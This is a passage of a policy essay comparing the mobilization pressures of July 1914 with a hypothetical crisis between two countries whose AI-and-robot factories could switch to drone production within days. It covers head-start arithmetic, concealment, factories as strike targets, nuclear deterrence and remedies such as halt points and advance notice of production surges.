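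Machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal, are scarce at the start, and today's economy has few robots that can work alone. This is partly why Binder expects the whole economy's first doubling to take several years, even though an automated sector within it would grow much faster. A government would also have to choose between using its machine tools to make weapon parts, such as those for drones, and using them to make more machines.

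Regulation would also slow the growth. Binder argues that it could not stop the growth for long, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. This political forecast is less certain than his arithmetic. A government could suspend building rules once a crisis began, but it would still lack the factories and power stations that the rules had already prevented.

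### Drones, missiles, ships and nuclear weapons

Small drones suit automated industry best. They have few parts, many of which civilian factories already make, and a bad batch costs little. Long-range drones need better engines and more explosives, so a factory with plenty of assembly robots would probably run short of engines and explosives first.

Advanced missiles depend on specialized components and often on another country's permission. Although the US president had approved the idea, in July 2026 Ukraine was still working towards an agreement to make missiles for the American Patriot air defence system. Katola's headline that Russia replaces missiles as fast as it fires them refers to production lines that were already running, so it does not show that a country can create a new arsenal in weeks.

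Ships vary widely in how long they take to build. American yards needed eight months for the first Liberty ship, a simple wartime freighter, and later averaged about six weeks. The aircraft carrier *Essex* took twenty months from keel laying to commissioning. Automation would probably speed up both, but a freighter is easier to build in large identical sections than a warship full of weapons, wiring and aircraft equipment.

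For nuclear weapons, the slow step is producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. A country with neither would need reactors or enrichment plants. Robots could help build and run them, but the processes themselves would still take time. A country that had kept its material after disarming could skip this step. Even without automated industry, its lead time might be weeks, as Schelling guessed for India.

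## Would rearmament in weeks recreate the pressures of 1914?

No two powers with automated industry have ever faced each other in a crisis, so the last case is hypothetical. Suppose two countries, A and B, have factories in which AI and robots do nearly all the work. They are quarrelling over a smaller country between them. Each has few drones in stock but could switch its civilian plants to making them within days. B's government hears that A may already have started and must decide whether to wait for proof.

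The general staffs of 1914 feared delay because of the way their armies mobilized. B's government has reason to share that fear only if rearmament works in a similar way.

| Condition | July 1914 | Hypothetical crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A short head start changes the outcome | Many generals thought so | For a few weeks, or for longer if capacity doubles in weeks |
| A country can hide its preparations | For a day or two | Possibly for weeks, if output is small |
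| It can pause or reverse them | With difficulty, for the first ten days or so | Easily in the factory, less easily once weapons are deployed |
| Preparation includes an attack | In Germany | Only if planners add one |
| A first strike can stop the rival's preparations | Only near the frontier | Yes, if production depends on a few plants |
| Leaders understand the plans | Bethmann probably did not | Uncertain |

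The last column is conjecture. It suggests that such a crisis would be easier to stop than July 1914, but that each side would know less about the other and have more to gain by attacking the other's industry.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose first that the factories run at a constant rate. Countries A and B each make 1,000 drones a day, A starts a week before B, and neither uses any.

| Day | A's total | B's total | A's lead |
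|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 to 1 |
| 14 | 14,000 | 7,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 28 | 28,000 | 21,000 | 33 per cent |
| 70 | 70,000 | 63,000 | 11 per cent |

A is always 7,000 drones ahead, but that lead matters less as the totals grow. A can therefore benefit from its early start only in the first few weeks, much as an army that mobilized early in 1914 had to use its lead before the enemy's last trains arrived.

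The lead lasts if rearmament also sets off industrial growth, so that each country's capacity starts doubling on the day it decides to rearm. Once both have started, A's capacity exceeds B's by a constant factor:

A's capacity ÷ B's capacity = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Lead in capacity after a 7-day head start | Lead in capacity after a 28-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 41 per cent | 4 times |
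| 6.5 weeks | 11 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 1 year | 1 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that automated industry would initially take about a year to double. At that rate, a month's head start hardly matters. They expect doubling times of weeks only much later.

Even then, this calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because a country whose industry can build more of itself would already be expanding it in peacetime to make cars and houses. If the two industries had kept pace with each other, they would have the same capacity, and A and B could compete only over how soon they converted their factories to military production.

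Peacetime growth in both countries greatly reduces the disadvantage of starting late. With a doubling time of 14 days and a head start of 28, A has made five times as many drones as B by day 56 if each industry starts growing only when it converts. If both industries were already growing, A has made only 25 per cent more, because B's factories are four times as large when B converts as A's were when A converted. With constant production, A would have made twice as many.

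Even if both sides could rearm in weeks, a country whose industry had fallen behind would be at a disadvantage. If industrial capacity doubled every 14 days, a country 28 days behind would have a quarter of its rival's capacity before either began to rearm. With a doubling time of a year, it would have to be two years behind to be at the same disadvantage. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also suggests that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could raise its owner's industrial productivity enough to shift the international distribution of power. A government that expected such a shift would have a motive for preventive war, like Germany's when it watched Russia build railways. Fast industrial growth seems more likely to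 create that motive than to create a race measured in days.

### How large a lead would be enough?

A two-to-one lead on day 14 may or may not be enough to win a war. *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper (Fearon 2011), models two states that decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. A unit is the amount a state can build before its rival sees the buildup and responds. Weapons accumulate from one period to the next. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds only if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender.

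If both states have *a* units, neither can win by secretly building one more as long as *a* + 1 is less than m × *a*. So each needs more than 1 ÷ (m − 1) units to be safe. Suppose a country can hide a week's production, or 7,000 drones.

| Advantage an attacker needs | Drones each side must exceed to be safe | Days to build them at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3,500 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 14,000 | 14 |
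| 1.1 to 1 | 70,000 | 70 |

Small arsenals are therefore the most sensitive to a head start, as Schelling argued about disarmed countries. Better monitoring also helps, because B would need only a seventh as many drones if it could detect A's production after a day instead of a week. In Fearon's model, however, two states may fight at the start if reaching a safe level of arms would cost them too much.

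The model leaves out any advantage from striking first. If A's drones could destroy B's in their warehouses, B would need more drones or safer storage.

### Hiding production

In 1914, calling up reservists revealed that a country was mobilizing. An automated factory could start making weapons without a similar call-up. If it can switch from delivery drones to armed ones by loading new software, it may look the same from outside before and after.

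Computing already presents a similar problem. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that observers probably can't tell from outward signs alone whether computing power is being used for civilian or military purposes. Charles Ferguson writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that the main ingredients of AI weapons, including drone designs, explosives and 3D printing, are already widespread and fairly easy to hide.

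Large-scale production would be harder to hide. A maker of delivery drones has no reason to order explosives every day, and 28,000 armed drones need a lot of storage space. A government probably couldn't hide the conversion of a national industry for a month. It might hide a week's output from a few plants, though, and that may be enough to give it an advantage if the rival has almost nothing.

Uncertainty could be more dangerous than successful concealment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to win. Convertible factories would also be hard to count. Joffre believed Germany was secretly mobilizing when it mostly was not, even though he could compare the German army with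 its normal peacetime state. A robot factory would be busy all year, so an anxious government could always find activity that looked suspicious.

### Stopping halfway

A factory can stop production and restart it the next day, keeping the drones it has already made, whereas an army corps that stopped halfway to the frontier in 1914 would have been less able to fight than before it left. A government with robot factories could also hold its position for longer because it would not have taken millions of people from their jobs, though its citizens would go without some of the goods the factories used to make.

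Weapons that are ready for use can recreate the pressure of 1914. In passages of *Arms and Influence* reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling compares the railways of 1914 with bombers that take off on a warning. If they are recalled, they land short of fuel, with tired crews, and are less ready than if they had stayed on the ground. Early missiles could have been as bad. If a missile could stay fuelled only for a short time, its owner would have had to fire it soon or lose the readiness it had gained, a pressure that solid fuel removed.

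Drones may also become less useful over time, though more slowly. Charles Ferguson reports that product cycles in Ukraine now last weeks, as makers adapt to changes at the front. A government whose new drones will be out of date in two months has some reason to use them before then. Software updates could help, but they can't fix hardware limits such as a slow engine.

AI could also weaken Moltke's objection that nobody could improvise a new deployment, since a planning system might write new schedules overnight for every factory, truck and launch site. Moltke also objected that the French might attack while the German army was facing east, and faster planning would not have removed that danger. A government able to redirect its forces may still not do so for fear of a similar attack.

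### Would the plan include an attack?

Building drones does not require crossing a frontier. In this respect, A and B would resemble France in 1914 rather than Germany, whose mobilization plan included a raid on Liège.

A modern staff might still make the same choice as Germany's, and it too would have a military reason. If the war depends on production, A's planners may want to hit B's factories before B has many drones, and they may write that strike into the rearmament plan. The government could then no longer order rearmament as a precaution.

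Automated defences could turn preparation for war into an attack without a government intending it. Charles Ferguson argues that only AI can respond fast enough to a raid by 10,000 AI-guided drones. If a government let such a system fire on launch sites across the border as well as on incoming drones, a false alarm could start the fighting. A government can limit this risk by letting the system shoot down only what enters its airspace. Rendall and colleagues worry more generally that a race would speed up the automation of war and leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

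### Factories as targets

No army in 1914 could have stopped another's mobilization by bombing its depots. Long-range drones now make a rival's industry much easier to attack. According to Charles Ferguson, Ukrainian drones can hit targets up to 1,000 miles away, and their attacks on the Russian oil industry have forced Russia to ration fuel.

A successful strike could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Suppose A spends its first 7,000 drones on day 7 to knock out half of B's production, just as B starts. From then on A makes 1,000 drones a day and B makes 500, so A keeps a two-to-one lead in new drones. By day 70 A has 63,000 of them and B has 31,500. Without the strike, A's lead would have shrunk to 11 per cent by then.

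The advantage A gains by attacking depends on how fast B can repair the damage. If B's robots restore full production in two weeks, B has 56,000 drones by day 70, and A's lead is about 12 per cent. A has then used 7,000 drones to prevent B from making 7,000, and has started a war. Automation could speed up both the attack and the repairs, so it isn't obvious which country it would favour.

Russian drone deliveries have kept growing while Ukraine has attacked Russian industry, which suggests that drone assembly is hard to stop from the air. The weak points of an automated arms industry are more likely to be power stations, chip factories, explosives plants and the data centres that run the robots. If the industry depends on only a few of these, a rival has a reason to strike early, which is dangerous for the industry's owner and for everyone else.

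### Would leaders understand the plans?

Schelling quotes the military historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance" of national leaders in 1914 about how their armies mobilized. Schelling adds that any leader on the brink of war would be inexperienced.

AI might help, since a chancellor could ask a planning system when the first troops would cross a border and get an answer in seconds. But Rendall and colleagues fear that leaders short of time would face huge streams of AI-generated data and rely on it too much. Fearon explains in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that better computers may not solve this, because nobody has real test data for forecasts of a war. It would therefore be very hard to tell whether an AI's predictions were better than a general's.

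The rearmament lead time would be a forecast of this kind. A and B could test converting a few plants, but neither would have converted a whole economy. In 1914 the staffs had the experience of earlier mobilizations and still misjudged one another's readiness. It would be even harder for a cabinet to know a plan that an AI system revised every night, unless someone made sure that ministers learned of important changes, such as a new target on the first day.

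### Why B might be able to wait

Nuclear weapons affect this problem more than any feature of the factories. Fearon argues that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even if the attacker has swarms of drones run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion by much stronger countries. If B had such forces, it could have 7,000 drones to A's 14,000 without fearing for its existence.

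To remove this protection, A would have to destroy nearly all of B's nuclear weapons at once or stop them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AGI could do either. An attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same moment, while B added decoys. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a smuggled bomb. He also points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, A would still need factories to build it and an army that could use it, which would give B time to respond.

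The production figures also support this conclusion. With steady output, a week's lead fades within a couple of months. If B noticed A's surge after a day and needed two more days to convert its plants, it would be only 3,000 drones behind. If A converted enough plants to threaten B's survival, B would probably notice.

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, four RAND researchers examined shifts in the balance of power and other routes to conflict. They thought AI was unlikely to cause a war.

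### Why B might not wait

The generals of 1914 overestimated the attacker's advantage and acted on that belief. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how this could happen again. If leaders come to think that masses of cheap autonomous weapons decide wars, each side will feel more pressure to out-produce the other. If they also think AI favours the attacker, each side will fear losing the advantage by waiting. The paper also cites a RAND assessment that quantity may become more cost-effective, but that sophisticated weapons will still have a role.

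Burdette et al. (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommend that the American military use AI for both mass and deception. Mass makes a head start in production more valuable, but deception reduces the value of a first strike because an attacker cannot be sure which launchers and factories are real.

Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons does not account for the fact that A could gain from its head start without invading B. A could use its two-to-one lead in the second week to occupy the smaller country, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and B would have to decide whether recovering the smaller country was worth that risk. B might therefore rush to match A even though neither could conquer the other.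 The most similar real dispute is over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

They are more doubtful that the United States and China would fight a preventive war, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike on a rival's AI programme might fail, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power risking war over apparently harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also warn that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack even if no such strike was possible.

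The pressure to move first seems weakest when both countries have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and the dispute threatens neither country's territory. It would be stronger in a dispute over a third country, and strongest between two countries with no nuclear weapons, small drone stocks, and industry concentrated in a few places.

### Recent comparisons with 1914

Several writers have compared the present with 1914, though seldom because of factories. James Lindsay's November 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, draws on his interview with the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad. In the interview, the Council's *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, Westad lists as parallels a retreat from globalization, new powers catching up with old ones, nationalism and international terrorism. He sees few similarities between the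 present and the Cold War.

These similarities between the two international systems suggest that a crisis could break out and spread, but they don't show that a few days' head start would matter in it. Lindsay mentions AI in only one sentence of his article, observing that it increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach.

Lindsay also takes from 1914 the lesson that wars can begin without leaders choosing them. This lesson is weaker than it sounds, since Trachtenberg, Copeland and Schuker agree that political leaders ordered mobilization knowing it would probably lead to war. Westad finds it "even more terrifying" that some people in 1914 thought war would be better now than later. This point is better supported and applies more directly to AI, since a government that expected a rival's industry to double every year while its own stagnated might think the same.

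In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s rather than to 1914. He describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and wants the two countries to move quickly to a new détente based on AI arms control.

Schelling's comparison fits a contest between two nuclear powers better than Westad's does, and it also fits the danger to factories. American bombers of the late 1950s stood close together on a few airfields, so a surprise attack could have destroyed many of them. Schelling thought this might push a government into attacking when it would rather wait. The mobilizations of 1914 are a better guide to the weeks in which both sides are preparing and neither has finished. Industry could not switch between civilian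 and military work in days in either period.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* makes a looser comparison, arguing that AGI turns a stalemate into a sprint. It describes an incentive for "preemption", meaning deploying an unfinished and unsafe AI system before a rival does, which requires no attack. Like the military staffs of 1914, each side knows that haste is dangerous but fears being second even more. The remedy would be different, because protecting factories from drones does not make an AI system safe.

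### Remedies

Governments could start by writing rearmament plans that they can halt. Schelling describes a procedure for American bombers under which they turn back unless they receive a further order to go on. A rearmament plan could similarly include stopping points at which production drops to its peacetime level unless the government renews the order. Germany's single deployment plan shows the value of also keeping alternatives ready. Ministers should rehearse the halt, because otherwise they may not learn until a crisis that their staff considers it impossible.

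Governments could also keep readiness separate from attack. One order would start production, and a second, which only the head of government could give, would allow weapons to cross the frontier. The Kaiser briefly separated readiness from attack by telegraph on 1 August 1914. A country could also build short-range interceptors first and strike drones later, so that its first surge of production would not threaten its rival. This works only if the rival can tell the two apart, for example because the interceptors are small and cannot reach the border. A factory that could switch to strike drones overnight would offer it little reassurance.

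A rival would gain less by striking first if a country spread production across many small assembly plants and kept spare transformers, stocks of engines and explosives, and robots trained for repairs. Storing a moderate number of drones would also help, because Fearon's arithmetic shows that a head start matters most when both sides begin with almost none. These measures cost money every year, and a rival may read a large stockpile as preparation for war, but a country can take them without anyone else's agreement.

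Notice of production surges requires cooperation. Brundage suggests several measures for AI, including advance notice of major new models, reciprocal visits to research facilities, and an accounting system that shows how a country has used most of its computing power. By analogy, A and B could announce and explain any large conversion of factories. They could also agree in advance on what each may do in response, with graded steps and clear triggers. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban crisis had shown the need for one.

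Charles Ferguson thinks reliable verification of AI weapons is nearly impossible, because a government can hide or falsify software and training data, and he argues that inspections would invite espionage. He invests in AI companies, which might lose from limits on AI, but his objection is serious. The objection applies more to software than to factories, which need power, explosives and transport that outsiders can partly observe. Even notice that isn't fully reliable would let a country explain an innocent surge before its rival reacted, although it would not stop a determined cheat.

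Dispersing factories would make notice less reliable. Inspectors can easily watch a few large plants, but an attacker can destroy them just as easily. Thousands of small workshops would survive an attack but would be almost impossible to monitor. Schelling describes a similar choice about nuclear forces, where money spent on warning of an attack could not be spent on surviving one. He thought forces that could survive without warning gave "double security", because their owner could safely wait and its rival knew it. For A and B, that favours spreading out the factories and accepting that each will know less about the other's production. A government that expects its industry to survive a surprise attack can ignore a doubtful report for a few days, whereas one that relies on notice has to worry whenever an expected announcement doesn't arrive.
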